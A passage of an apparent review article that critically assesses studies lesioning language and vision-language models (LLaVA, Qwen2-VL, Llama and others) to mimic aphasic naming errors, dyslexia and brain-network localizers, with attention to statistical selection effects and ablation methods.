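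| Response | Example | Patients | Damaged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | | 47.3% | 39.9% |
| No response | | 21.9% | 27.2% |
| Formal error | "Pair" for pear | 11.6% | 2.1% |
| Neologism | "sassd" for tractor | 8.0% | 21.1% |
| Unrelated word | "Ideas" for tractor | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Semantic error | "corn" for peas | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| Mixed error | "Pencil" for pen | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Individual runs vary widely around these averages, so the table doesn't rule out good matches. But on average the model invents too many words and makes far too few formal errors, the patients' most common kind of spoken mistake. Even when the most susceptible layer was damaged, formal errors peaked at about 8 per cent of responses, compared with 38 per cent in the patients who made mostly this kind of error. Four of the six patients whom no run matched were in that group. The study's only example of a formal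 error is a poor one, because a patient who said "pair" would have named the pear correctly.

### The best of 200,000 runs

A figure like 97.8 per cent depends heavily on how many runs the researchers try for each patient. If a fraction q of all runs match a patient, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen runs matches is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If only one run in 1,000 matches a certain patient, 4,000 runs have a 98 per cent chance of including a match. If only one run in 100,000 matches, the chance is about 4 per cent with 4,000 runs and about 86 per cent with 200,000. A search this large can therefore find a match for a patient whom the damaged model hardly ever resembles.

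Yang and colleagues report enough figures to show this happening in their own data:

| How the run is chosen | Patients matched in at least six categories |
|---|---|
| One run at random | 13.4% |
| Best of 5 random runs | 34.9% |
| Best of 4,000 (every setting, one seed) | 90.9% |
| Best of 200,000 (every setting, every seed) | 97.8% |
| Median of 50 seeds at the patient's best setting | 55.8% |

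The best of five runs matched 35 per cent of patients. It would have matched 51 per cent if all patients had been equally easy to match, so some patients must match many runs and others very few.

The last row is probably the fairest summary. It shows how the setting that produced each patient's best run usually performs. The typical run at that setting still matched six categories for 155 patients, but for another 117 the match depended on an unusually good seed. Yang and colleagues suggest that damaging particular units gives a more precise fit to an individual. That may be true, but picking the best of 50 seeds would have the same effect. Even the 55.8 per cent is somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked each patient's setting from 4,000.

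The researchers created a baseline to check whether the model's profiles resemble patients' in how the categories combine, not just in each category separately. They generated synthetic profiles from the statistics of the model's output, drew five, and counted the patients matched by at least one. They then did the same with five real runs. At six categories, the real runs matched 34.9 per cent of patients and the synthetic profiles matched 25.8 per cent, a 1.35-fold advantage for the real runs. At five categories, the real runs had no advantage (62.7 against 63.4 per cent).

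The 1.35-fold advantage is hard to interpret because the main text and the supplement describe the synthetic profiles differently. According to the main text, the researchers drew each category independently, which removes any relationship between categories. Unless they rescaled the results, many of these profiles would not add up to 175 responses, and this alone would put them at a disadvantage. According to the supplement, they drew the profiles from a bell-shaped distribution with the same averages and correlations as the real ones. In that case, the advantage must come from some other property of the real profiles.

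The bigger problem is that the baseline stops at five draws. Nobody knows how many patients the synthetic profiles would match if they also had 200,000 chances, but it could be nearly all of them. Yang and colleagues tested the headline figure for significance against the 13.4 per cent for a single random run, which almost any large search would beat. Choosing each patient's run using half of the pictures and scoring it on the other half would be a simple way to settle the matter.

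### Which units, and which setting?

If damage to particular units explained a patient's errors, it should matter which units receive the noise. Yang and colleagues tested this by restricting the noise to "language units", the units whose activity differed most from picture to picture during naming. Using 20 of the seeds and the median rule, they matched 58.3 per cent of patients with language units and 59.4 per cent with units drawn from the whole layer. They present the similar rates as a sign that the main result is robust. The similarity also makes it less likely that the lucky seeds worked by damaging units with a special role in naming. However, "language units" is too strong a label, because a comparison between pictures doesn't separate language from anything else the model does with an image.

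Very different settings can also fit the same patient. For each of six patients, the setting that produced the best single run differed from the one that did best across seeds. One patient's errors matched the effect of weak noise in 10 per cent of layer 10 and also the effect of stronger noise in 30 per cent of layer 34. Yang and colleagues therefore regard a setting as a compact description of the patient's errors and warn against reading it as a claim about the patient's brain.

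In a preliminary comparison with 81 patients, the researchers also tried setting weights to zero instead of adding noise. Noise produced more matches, particularly matches in all seven categories, which is one reason they chose it. The choice is understandable, but it means they had begun searching for a good match before the 200,000 runs.

### The same pictures

A model could reproduce a patient's mixture of errors while failing on entirely different pictures. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility using data from 88 patients who had taken the naming test repeatedly during treatment studies, in a total of 1,007 sessions. For each of the 175 pictures, they calculated how often the patients made each kind of error and how often the damaged model did, averaged over all its settings and seeds. They then measured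 how well the two rankings of the pictures agreed.

This time they separated invented words into nonwords, which share sounds with the target, and neologisms, which don't. The last column of the table shows where each error arises according to two-step theories of naming, such as Dell's.

| Response | Rank correlation, patients and model | Source in two-step theories |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 | |
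| Unrelated word | 0.44 | Choosing the word |
| No response | 0.42 | Either step |
| Mixed error | 0.41 | Choosing the word |
| Nonword | 0.35 | Assembling the sounds |
| Semantic error | 0.32 | Choosing the word |
| Formal error | 0.11 (not significant) | Assembling the sounds |
| Neologism | 0.08 (not significant) | Assembling the sounds |

A correlation of 0.5 means that the two rankings share about a quarter of their variation. This is modest but better evidence of a resemblance than the matched profiles, because nobody picked the best run for each patient. The damage also seems to be responsible for the correlation, since the intact model's successes correlated with the patients' at only 0.13.

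"Stethoscope" and "microscope" were among the hardest words for both the patients and the model. Some of the disagreement between them was unrelated to language. Patients named the ball 63 per cent of the time, but the model did so only 4 per cent of the time because it misread the drawing. The correlation for correct answers rose to 0.56 when the researchers left out the 13 pictures with the least similar error profiles, but removing the worst disagreements would improve almost any correlation.

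### The argument from a missing stage

Yang and colleagues use these results to draw a conclusion about people. Dell's model is not independent evidence that speakers first choose a word and then assemble its sounds, because its designers built in both steps. LLaVA's designers had neither step in mind, and the model appears to have only one.

When LLaVA names a picture, words with related meanings compete and get higher probabilities than unrelated words. But the model doesn't retrieve speech sounds one by one or arrange them into syllables. It picks from about 32,000 tokens, which were built from letters that often occur together in text.

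The errors people make while choosing a word should therefore occur on the same pictures as the model's errors, since the model also has to choose between words, but the errors people make while assembling sounds should not, since the model has no such stage. If only the word-choice errors match the model's, Yang and colleagues argue, the two stages must be separable in people too.

The absence of any correlation for formal errors and neologisms fits the prediction. So does the fact that patients produced more nonwords when the target word was long, but the model did not. The patients' pattern would be expected if each extra sound is another chance for error.

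One problem with the argument is that the researchers already knew that formal errors were the exception. They acknowledge that they had reported the shortage of these errors in their earlier study of error profiles. The new result does add something, because making few formal errors isn't the same as making them on the wrong pictures, but it is less impressive than a prediction made without that knowledge.

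Nonwords are a more serious problem. Two-step theories attribute them to the assembly of sounds, so they should have behaved like formal errors. Instead they correlated slightly better than semantic errors did. Yang and colleagues had classed nonwords and missing responses as uncertain beforehand, so they predicted four of the six positive correlations. To explain the nonword result, they later suggested that difficult pictures produce garbled output in both people and the model, though for different reasons.

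That explanation is reasonable, but it could also account for most of the other correlations. If a picture is hard for both people and the model, perhaps because the object is unfamiliar, both will make more errors of nearly every kind on it. Their semantic errors would then correlate even if they made them in completely different ways. To rule this out, the researchers would have to correct for each picture's overall difficulty, for example by measuring what share of the failures on it were semantic errors. The correlations in the table do not include such a correction.

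Mislabelled responses may also help explain the missing correlation for formal errors. In the study of error profiles, Yang and colleagues rechecked the classifier's labels against the test's own definition of similar sound. Only 63 per cent of the responses labelled as formal errors were real words that sounded like the target. With so many wrong labels, the model's formal errors were unlikely to correlate well with the patients'. The correlation did reach 0.27 when the damage was in layer 19, which is unlikely to be chance even allowing for the 40 layers tested.

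The patients and the model also fail in different ways. On 117 of the 175 pictures, the most common failure for both was to give no response. On the other 58, the patients' most common error always differed from the model's. Yang and colleagues say their argument predicts this, because patients make sound-based errors and the model cannot. But the model invents words more often than patients do. Most of these nonwords do not sound close to the target. Even among those that shared any sound with it, only about a third kept at least half of its sounds.

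They also argue that the model matches severe patients worst because these patients make the most sound-based errors. But they report a correlation of −0.75 between a patient's Aphasia Quotient and the quality of the best match. A high quotient means mild aphasia, so if the sign is right, the severe patients matched best.

The six matching categories have appeared in only one set-up. The researchers damaged four smaller models using different software, and in each of them only one or two categories correlated with the patients' errors. When they ran the original LLaVA through the same software, its matching categories also fell from six to one or two. The software therefore accounts for at least part of the difference, and it isn't clear which version, if either, more accurately reflects the effects of damage.

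The smaller models' correct answers still correlated with the patients', at between 0.21 and 0.27, but each figure is also the highest from a search of up to 3,200 settings for that model. With 175 pictures, correlations between unrelated rankings have a standard deviation of about 0.076, and the highest of 3,000 independent ones would be around 0.26. The settings are not independent, so chance alone would probably produce a somewhat lower maximum, but the reported p-values still don't account for the number of settings tested.

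Yang and colleagues propose a much better experiment, which is to add a component trained on speech to a model like LLaVA. If the model's formal errors then began to occur on the same pictures as the patients', neither general difficulty nor bad labels would easily explain the match.

### From errors to brain damage

In February 2026, before these studies of naming errors, Fridriksson and colleagues compared damaged models with patients' brain scans. They call their method the Brain-LLM Unified Model (BLUM) and propose it as an outside standard for judging interpretability research. Fridriksson and one co-author have ownership interests in companies that hold patents on it.

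The method begins with patients only. Lesion-symptom mapping goes from the site of damage to the deficit, and BLUM goes the other way. The researchers had scans and naming errors for 214 stroke survivors, and scans and answers to sentence-completion questions for 184. For each of 24 language-related regions in the left hemisphere, they fitted an equation of this form:

predicted damage = a + b₁ × (share of semantic errors) + b₂ × (share of phonemic errors) + …

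Damage means the proportion of a region that the stroke destroyed. To test the equations, the researchers predicted each patient's damage from equations fitted to all the other patients. Naming errors and sentence-completion errors both predicted damage best in the superior longitudinal fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that connects the front of the brain with the back. Naming errors accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in damage between patients, and sentence-completion errors for 21 per cent.

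More information about the patients improves the predictions considerably. In *Inverse symptom–lesion mapping in human aphasia*, Newman-Norlund, Warren and colleagues (2026) used about 200 measurements from 296 patients, including comprehension, repetition and right arm strength, but no language model. They accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in the same bundle of fibres, and for more than 30 per cent in 16 of 64 regions. Their results suggest that the proportions of errors on a single test provide only part of the information about a lesion that can be obtained from a patient's behaviour.

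Fridriksson and colleagues next gave both tests to damaged copies of LLaVA and put the resulting error profiles into the equations. Each run produced a "virtual lesion", 24 numbers describing the brain damage that a patient with those errors would probably have. They found the five patients whose error profiles were closest to the model's, averaged these patients' real lesions, and correlated the average with the virtual lesion. For comparison, they did the same with random groups of five patients, 2,000 times for each run.

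The closest patients gave a higher correlation than the random groups in 67.1 per cent of 1,987 naming runs and 68.3 per cent of 2,228 sentence-completion runs, where chance would give 50 per cent. The median gain in correlation was small, at 0.073 for naming and 0.081 for sentence completion. The mean gain for naming was 0.013, well below the median, so in some runs the closest patients must have given much lower correlations than the random groups.

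The percentages also apply only to a selection of runs. The researchers first removed runs with hardly any errors, runs in which the model almost never responded, and runs with nearly all their errors in one category. There is a case for removing these runs, since such profiles carry little information.

The p-values, which are below one in a billion trillion, exaggerate the evidence because their calculation assumes that every run is independent. The sentence-completion test had just ten items, so many runs probably had identical profiles. Runs with identical profiles produce the same virtual lesion and the same five patients, yet the statistical test counts each run as new evidence.

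### Would any profile pass?

The equations and the five closest patients both come from the same set of patients, and LLaVA contributes only a handful of percentages. Suppose someone made up a profile of 50 per cent correct answers, 20 per cent semantic errors and no response to the rest, without damaging any model. The equations would return the damage typical of patients with roughly those errors. The five closest patients would also have roughly those errors, and their scans would have helped to determine the equations. Their lesions should therefore resemble the prediction more than the lesions of random patients do.

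The made-up profile would pass because people's errors are related to their lesion sites, as the researchers had already shown in the first step. A profile from Dell's model, or from a patient at another hospital, would probably pass for the same reason. The test has some value, since a profile unlike any patient's might well fail. But passing shows little more than that the model's proportions of errors fall within the human range, and comparing the profiles directly would be a simpler way to check that.

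Fridriksson and colleagues randomised the patients in their comparison, but they would need to vary the profiles instead to learn something about LLaVA. They could run the test on invented profiles and on the model's own profiles with the categories shuffled. Testing real patients whose data were not used to fit the equations would show how high the pass rate can reasonably go. If invented profiles also pass about 67 per cent of the time, the result is not evidence about language models.

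The same difficulty affects their other main finding. They compared the 200 runs most prone to semantic errors with the 200 most prone to phonemic errors. The virtual lesions had relatively more damage along the ventral (meaning) route in the semantic runs and along the dorsal (sound) route in the phonemic runs. Fridriksson and colleagues admit that this pattern may come from the patients' data. It is hard to see where else it could come from, since the equations give the same answer for the same percentages regardless of who made the errors.

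### Working back from errors to a layer

Fridriksson and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which researchers start from a patient's errors and look for the damage to the model that best reproduces them. If the best-matching damage were consistently in one group of layers for patients who have trouble with meaning, and in another for patients who have trouble with sounds, this would be evidence that the model is organised somewhat like the brain. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues came close to running this test in *Recovering Lesion Parameters from Aphasic Picture Naming Error Profiles* (August 2026).

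They trained a second, small neural network to predict from a damaged model's answers which layer the noise had hit, what share of the units it had affected, and how strong it was. The network's input was 166 measurements of each run, including the proportions of errors and the model's confidence in its answers. On new runs it identified the exact layer 14.8 per cent of the time, against 2.5 per cent for guessing, and came within five layers 77.6 per cent of the time, against 27.5 per cent for guessing. (The task was slightly unfair, because one in 11 of the settings damaged no units and so left no layer to find.) It was better at estimating the share of damaged units, accounting for 57 per cent of the variation.

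Yang and colleagues then damaged a fresh copy of LLaVA according to the network's estimates. In 81.4 per cent of 4,840 cases, the fresh copy's error profile closely resembled the original profile. Whether the network had identified the exact layer made no detectable difference to the resemblance.

In a repeat of the experiment, the figure was 79.9 per cent. It fell to 62.8 per cent when the researchers replaced the estimated layer with a random one, and to 42.4 per cent when they kept the estimated layer but used the same average amount of damage every time. The amount of damage therefore affects the error profile more than its location does, although location still matters. The standard for a close resemblance also does not seem very strict, since the figure was still 42.4 per cent when the amount of damage was not matched to the patient.

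Finally, they applied the network to the 278 patients. Only 12 of the 166 measurements exist for patients, so the researchers filled in the rest with averages. Among the 110 patients with a known diagnosis, the mean estimated layer was 11 for global aphasia, 12 for Broca's, 13 for conduction, 22 for Wernicke's and 23 for anomic aphasia. Only Broca's and anomic aphasia differed reliably from each other, although the means appear to fall into two groups. Global and Wernicke's aphasia had just five patients each.

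The estimated share of damaged units distinguished the diagnoses better. It was highest for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia, at 55 per cent. But the network also estimated that 39 per cent of the units were damaged for 12 stroke survivors without aphasia. This estimate is possible, because LLaVA can still name most pictures with a lot of noise in its late layers. But a network that defaults to average values when a profile contains little information would also be expected to give such an estimate.

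## Removing units chosen with brain-imaging tests

Researchers who search through thousands of lesions can find one that matches a patient's symptoms by chance. They can avoid this problem by choosing what to damage before they look at any symptoms. Neuroscientists already have tests, called localizers, that identify the brain regions involved in an ability. A localizer compares the brain's responses to two sets of stimuli that differ mainly in how much they engage that ability. In November 2024, a team from MIT and EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, released a study that used the same stimuli to pick units in language models and then ablated those units.

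### From the scanner to the model

Neuroscientists find a person's language network by scanning the brain while the person reads sentences and strings of nonwords. Reading either involves recognising letters, but only the sentences have grammar and meaning. The regions that respond more to the sentences make up the language network, and they lie mostly in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere. They respond only weakly to music or arithmetic. People with damage in these regions alone can lose much of their language and still calculate, reason and work out what others are thinking.

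AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, turned this test into a lesion experiment with five steps:

1. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of nonwords, such as "ot momp vo detlerence frot mogs elibonce", all 12 words long.
2. They recorded the value of every unit at the end of every layer, after the model had read the last token.
3. For each unit, they calculated how reliably its values for sentences exceeded its values for nonwords.
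4. They ranked the units by this measure and selected the top 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 or 1 per cent.
5. They set those units to zero and tested the model, then did the same with equal numbers of units drawn at random from the rest.

The measure in the third step is Welch's t:

t = (mean for sentences − mean for nonwords) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the unit's values in the two conditions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of stimuli. Suppose a unit averages 3.0 for sentences and 2.8 for nonwords, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. With 240 stimuli of each kind, t is about 4.4, which is strong evidence of a real difference. With ten of each, t is about 0.9, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

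A unit in this study is one entry in the residual stream. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers with 4,096 entries each, or 131,072 units, so a 1 per cent lesion removes 1,310. Setting an entry to zero at the end of a layer erases everything earlier layers added to it, which is harsher than ablating the output of a single attention head or feed-forward layer.

### The language lesion

AlKhamissi and colleagues lesioned ten models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Two of their tests, SyntaxGym and BLiMP, measure knowledge of grammar, and the third, GLUE, covers broader understanding, such as whether a film review is positive. These are the average scores of the ten models:

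| Units set to zero | SyntaxGym | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 82.7% | 56.5% |
| 0.125%, language | 62.8% | 71.7% | 48.5% |
| 0.125%, random | 80.4% | 82.5% | 56.2% |
| 1%, language | 34.4% | 58.7% | 41.3% |
| 1%, random | 78.0% | 80.8% | 54.0% |

Guessing gives 50 per cent on BLiMP, so the largest language lesion destroyed most of the knowledge that the test can detect. Random lesions of the same size lowered the score by only two or three points. Given the words "The quick brown fox", the Mistral model with a language lesion continued with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". After a random lesion, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". The study did not score the output for symptoms of aphasia, and text like this looks more like a mechanical failure than anything a patient would say.

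The effect varied a lot between models. Removing 0.125 per cent of the units (46 units) from the smaller Gemma model cut its BLiMP score from 81 to 56 per cent. Removing the same share from Llama 3.1 (163 units) lowered its score only from 82 to 80 per cent.

The selected units also resembled the brain's language network in some ways. They responded more to new sentences than to scrambled words, equations or computer code. They predicted the brain activity of people reading sentences better than random units did, but only when the researchers used few of them. With 1 per cent of the units, the size of the largest lesion, the advantage was no longer reliable.

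In people, a lesion that impairs language often spares other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues concede that they could not show this in models, because a model without its language units cannot understand its input and so fails at any task given in words. EPFL's news article about the work nonetheless includes a comparison with stroke patients who have severe language problems "while everything else is intact". The experiment doesn't support that part of the comparison.

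### Arithmetic and other people's beliefs

Neuroscientists also have localizers for the multiple demand network, which is active during many kinds of difficult problems, and for the network involved in theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted both. For the first, they contrasted sums using numbers between 100 and 200 with sums using numbers up to 20. For the second, they contrasted ten stories about someone with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign. They then removed the top 1 per cent of units from ten instruction-tuned models.

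The results were much weaker than for language. On a set of multiple-choice maths questions, the models lost 3.2 points on average after the arithmetic lesion and 1.8 points after random lesions. On questions about characters' beliefs, they lost 4.9 points after the theory-of-mind lesion and 4.8 after random ones. The researchers saw signs of specialisation for maths in three models and for theory of mind in four.

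Some of the individual results have little to do with reasoning about minds. The model Phi-3.5 originally answered 51 per cent of the false-belief questions and 86 per cent of the true-belief questions correctly. Both the theory-of-mind lesion and the random lesions lowered its false-belief score to 18 per cent and raised its true-belief score to at least 97 per cent. The damaged model seems to have named the object's real location, whatever the character believed.

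The localizers may be flawed. Ranking units always produces a top 1 per cent, even in a model with no specialised units. With ten stories of each kind, chance alone would give the top 1 per cent of units t-values above about 2.6. The arithmetic localizer has more stimuli, 100 of each kind, but the hard and easy sums also differ in the size of their numbers. Each sum came with its answer, so the model did not have to calculate, and the localizer could have selected units that respond to three-digit numbers.

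Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), including two members of the original team, ran a tougher test in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They applied the maths and theory-of-mind localizers to 11 language models and five vision-language models, with 3 billion to 90 billion parameters. They removed the 1 per cent of units that the localizer ranked highest, the 1 per cent it ranked lowest or a random 1 per cent, then tested each ability on three benchmarks. If the localizers worked, removing the highest-ranked units should have harmed performance most.

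Removing the units that responded most strongly to a contrast did not reliably do more harm than removing other units on any of the six benchmarks. On one set of maths questions, removing the units with the weakest responses did significantly more harm. The localizers also failed to separate maths from theory of mind, since units chosen with the maths localizer affected theory-of-mind scores more than units chosen with the theory-of-mind localizer did. Jamaa and colleagues conclude that a strong response to a contrast is not good evidence that a unit matters for the task.

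The result for the bottom units is less strange if the ranking ran from the most positive difference to the most negative. The bottom units would then be those that responded more strongly to the easy sums than to the hard ones, and a model may well need such units for maths. The result would still count against the localizer, which is meant to find the units that matter most. Jamaa and colleagues did not retest the language localizer, so their findings don't change the language result.

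They suggest using more varied stimuli, which Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) did for theory of mind in *On Emergent Social World Models*. This team built four localizers from earlier brain-imaging studies, covering false beliefs, intentions in conversation, economic games and moral judgements. GPT-5 wrote 100 new items for each condition, such as a story in which Mia moves Tom's keys while he is out running. Besides pooling all the comparisons, the team used a stricter "conjunctive" method. In brain imaging, a conjunction normally requires a region to pass every comparison separately, so one unusual set of stories is not enough to select it.

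With these larger sets, Tsvilodub and colleagues report causal evidence for theory-of-mind units, which the original study lacked. They also asked whether models use the same units for pragmatic reasoning, which is needed to interpret hints, irony and other indirect language. Across 48 models, scores on theory-of-mind and pragmatic tasks correlated at 0.68, and the researchers call their overall evidence for shared mechanisms "suggestive". If the two abilities do share mechanisms, a theory-of-mind lesion should also impair the understanding of irony, and that impairment would not be evidence that the lesion was imprecise.

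### A lesion that impairs reading

In EPFL's article, AlKhamissi wondered whether a model that accepts images would keep its visual abilities after losing its language units. Another EPFL group, which also included AlKhamissi, used such a model to study reading in *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models* (Honarmand, Sharma and colleagues, 2025). They started from the visual word form area, a patch of cortex at the lower back of the left hemisphere that specialises in recognising written words and tends to be less active in people with dyslexia.

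The researchers showed the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2-VL pictures of written words, scrambled words, faces and objects from a brain-imaging study. They ranked the model's units by how much more strongly they responded to words than to the other pictures. Then they set a growing share of the top units to zero until the model's score on a reading test fell below 65 per cent, one standard deviation below the human average. This required zeroing 6.89 per cent of the units in the feed-forward layers of the model's language-processing part.

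In the reading test, ROAR, the model sees one string of letters at a time and has to judge whether it is a real word. The researchers set aside 100 strings to check the result. They also gave the model 12 Raven's matrices, which are visual puzzles with a missing piece, and a test of matching sentences to pictures. The sentences came as text, so the model did not have to read them from an image. The table gives the changes in score on the study's normalised scale.

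| Test | Word-form units removed | Random units removed from the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising real words (ROAR) | −32% | −21% |
| Visual puzzles (Raven) | No reliable change | −21% |
| Matching sentences to pictures | +10% | −13% |

The random lesion also impaired reading considerably. The word-form lesion differed mainly in how little else it impaired, which is the evidence of selective harm that the language study couldn't provide. After it, the model still followed written instructions and understood sentences. Honarmand and colleagues found a similar contrast between reading and puzzles in two other models, Molmo and Pixtral.

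The researchers kept enlarging the lesion until a reading deficit appeared, so the deficit was guaranteed, at least on the items used to set the lesion's size. They also chose which type of layer to lesion based on the results. When they removed word-selective units from the vision encoder, from the part that connects vision to language, or from the attention layers, puzzle scores fell faster than reading scores. A unit that responds strongly to words therefore does not necessarily matter more for reading than for puzzles. The fairest interpretation is that one of the four kinds of layer they tried contains units with a selective role in reading.

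Twelve puzzles are also too few to rule out a mild loss. The researchers repeated the experiment with 20 different samples of localizer pictures but the same puzzles, so their statistics measure how much the results vary with the choice of pictures, not the choice of puzzles. Some of the reading errors are also unlike those of any human reader. The model gave no answer for the word "accustomed" and described the made-up word "hus" as a term for an edible kind of corn.

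### The comparison with dyslexic readers

Honarmand and colleagues then compared the model with dyslexic adults, using test items and data from a 2023 study by Steven Luke and colleagues. Some items were confusing because they sounded like real words, such as "beaf" for "beef", and others because their letters were out of order, such as "golve" for "glove". The model's accuracy fell by 8 per cent on the sound items, close to the 9 per cent deficit in dyslexic readers. On the letter-order items, the dyslexic readers had a 6 per cent deficit, but the model's decline was not statistically significant.

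Honarmand and colleagues conclude that the model has a phonological deficit, meaning trouble with the sounds of words, and that this agrees with the dominant theory of dyslexia. Luke and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same readers in their paper *Dyslexics exhibit an orthographic, not a phonological deficit in lexical decision*. Honarmand and colleagues suggest that some of those readers may also have had other disorders, which is possible, but they have no data on it.

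The evidence for a purely phonological deficit in the model is also thin. The p-value for the letter-order items was about 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers would have to compare the two declines directly to show that the lesion affects one kind of item more than the other. The model was not trained on speech, and "beaf" resembles "beef" in spelling as well as in sound, so the lesion may make the model worse at rejecting strings that look almost like words.

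The lesioned model read some fonts better than Arial, including Comic Sans and OpenDyslexic, which was designed for dyslexic readers. It read Papyrus worse. The intact model read all the fonts about equally well. Honarmand and colleagues propose using such models to design new fonts. However, they chose the fonts from earlier work, expert recommendations and personal reports, and did not compare the model's scores with dyslexic people's scores on the same words and fonts. Any damage that leaves a model reading near the limit of its ability may also make it sensitive to changes in print that a competent reader can ignore.

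A more basic problem with calling this dyslexia is that Qwen2-VL learnt to read well and then lost part of the ability. Its closest human parallel is therefore alexia after a stroke in the visual word form area, which Honarmand and colleagues mention, rather than developmental dyslexia. People with this kind of alexia often read letter by letter and are much slower with long words, so a better test would check whether the model's errors increase with word length.

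Researchers disagree about whether an underactive word form area causes dyslexia or results from years of reading less, as Honarmand and colleagues acknowledge. Damaging a trained model cannot settle this, because researchers impair the units first and then measure the effect on reading. To model the developmental disorder, they would have to impair the units before or during training and see how well the model learnt to read. They could also impair something else, such as the model's access to the sounds of words, and check whether word-selective units still developed. If those units didn't develop, an underactive word form area could be a consequence of dyslexia.

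### Units with extreme values

The most direct criticism of the language lesion comes from Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* Some units in language models have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Models depend on these units so heavily that even storing their values less precisely can ruin performance. Hanna and colleagues argue that a method based on differences in activity will tend to select these units because their values are large. Setting them to zero would then ruin the model's performance whether or not they had anything to do with language.

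Random controls don't resolve this objection, because if only a handful of the 131,072 units are extreme, a random 1 per cent will usually miss most of them. The results for the smaller Gemma model suggest that a few units can be critical. Removing a random 0.5 per cent of its units did almost nothing, but removing a random 1 per cent cut its average SyntaxGym score over three draws from 80 to 66 per cent. If two of those draws did no harm and the third did as much damage as the smallest language lesion, the averages on both grammar tests would be within a point of those reported. The random draws excluded the selected language units, so any critical units they hit were outside the supposed language network.

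The objection is weaker at explaining why the localizer would select extreme units. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by t, the difference between conditions divided by the variability of the unit's values. Multiplying all of a unit's values by 20 leaves t unchanged, so large values alone would not rank a unit highly. An extreme unit could still rank highly if it responded differently to sentences and nonwords, perhaps simply because their tokens differ in how common they are. It would be easy to test for this by drawing the random units from those with equally large values, or by replacing each unit's value with its mean instead of zero.

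The objection probably applies less to the reading lesion. Honarmand and colleagues silenced units inside feed-forward layers rather than erasing entries of the residual stream, and their lesion left two of the three abilities they tested intact. The damaged model improved at matching sentences to pictures, which would be unlikely if it had lost its most critical units.

Second, Hanna and colleagues object that impairing a model's language doesn't show that the damaged units serve language in particular. They make this point about an earlier study that set weights to zero, but it also applies to the language lesion. Lesioning units that a model needs for everything would lower its grammar scores too.

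### Circuits for grammar and for reasoning

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023), Kyle Mahowald and colleagues had proposed a distinction that makes this second objection testable. Formal competence is getting the form of language right, including grammar and word meanings. Functional competence is using language to do things, which also requires reasoning, world knowledge and an understanding of other people. The brain's language network handles formal competence, and other regions handle most of the rest.

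Hanna and colleagues looked for the same division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used five formal tasks, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", and five functional ones, such as naming the capital of France. For each task they searched for a circuit, the smallest set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers that can do the task almost as well as the whole model. To test a circuit, they left its connections alone and gave every other connection the values from a contrasting input, such as "The key on the cabinet". This is a form of resample ablation, so it avoids the problem with zeros. They measured the circuit's faithfulness as

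F = (circuit's score − score on the contrasting input) / (whole model's score − score on the contrasting input)

An F of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. The researchers enlarged each circuit until F reached 0.85, which usually took less than 3 per cent of the connections.

If models had a single language network, the circuits for the five formal tasks should have had many connections in common. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The median was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks and 0.11 for a formal task paired with a functional one. Two circuits of 100 connections each would reach 0.15 by sharing about 26. Much of the overlap came from the feed-forward layers, all of which were in every circuit. The brain's language network, by contrast, responds to grammar and word meaning in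 the same places.

Hanna and colleagues also tested how well the circuit for one task could perform another. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 between tasks of different types. When they grouped tasks by these scores, all the formal tasks fell into one cluster. They take this as evidence of some separation between formal and functional mechanisms. The separation is weak, however, because a circuit for one formal task typically recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another.

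### Selective damage in larger models

The closest thing to a reply is *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, from August 2026. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) argue that "functional competence" combines abilities that are separate in the brain. They divided 46 tasks into language, formal reasoning (maths, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, and tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

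They did not use a localizer. Each item had an original and an alternative version with different correct answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". They scored each feed-forward unit by

score = (value on the original − value on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how much the model's preference for the right answer changes when the unit's value changes. A unit scores highly only if it responds to the difference and affects the answer, whereas a localizer tests only whether it responds to the difference. Han and colleagues took the top 0.1 per cent of units for one task, replaced their values during a second task with those from the alternative versions of that task's items, and measured how much accuracy on it fell.

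On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. The 25.9-point drop exaggerates how much the model depends on these units, because replacing a unit's value with one that points to the wrong answer pushes the model toward that answer. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment on one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with other kinds of ablation. The table gives the average loss in accuracy, in points.

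| Domain used to choose the units | Swapped values: same domain | Swapped values: other domains | Zeros: same domain | Zeros: other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 0.4 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Zeroing the units causes much smaller losses, but the pattern still holds, as it does with mean ablation. Zeroing can therefore reveal selective harm when researchers choose the units well. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between domains was not statistically significant across the six models.

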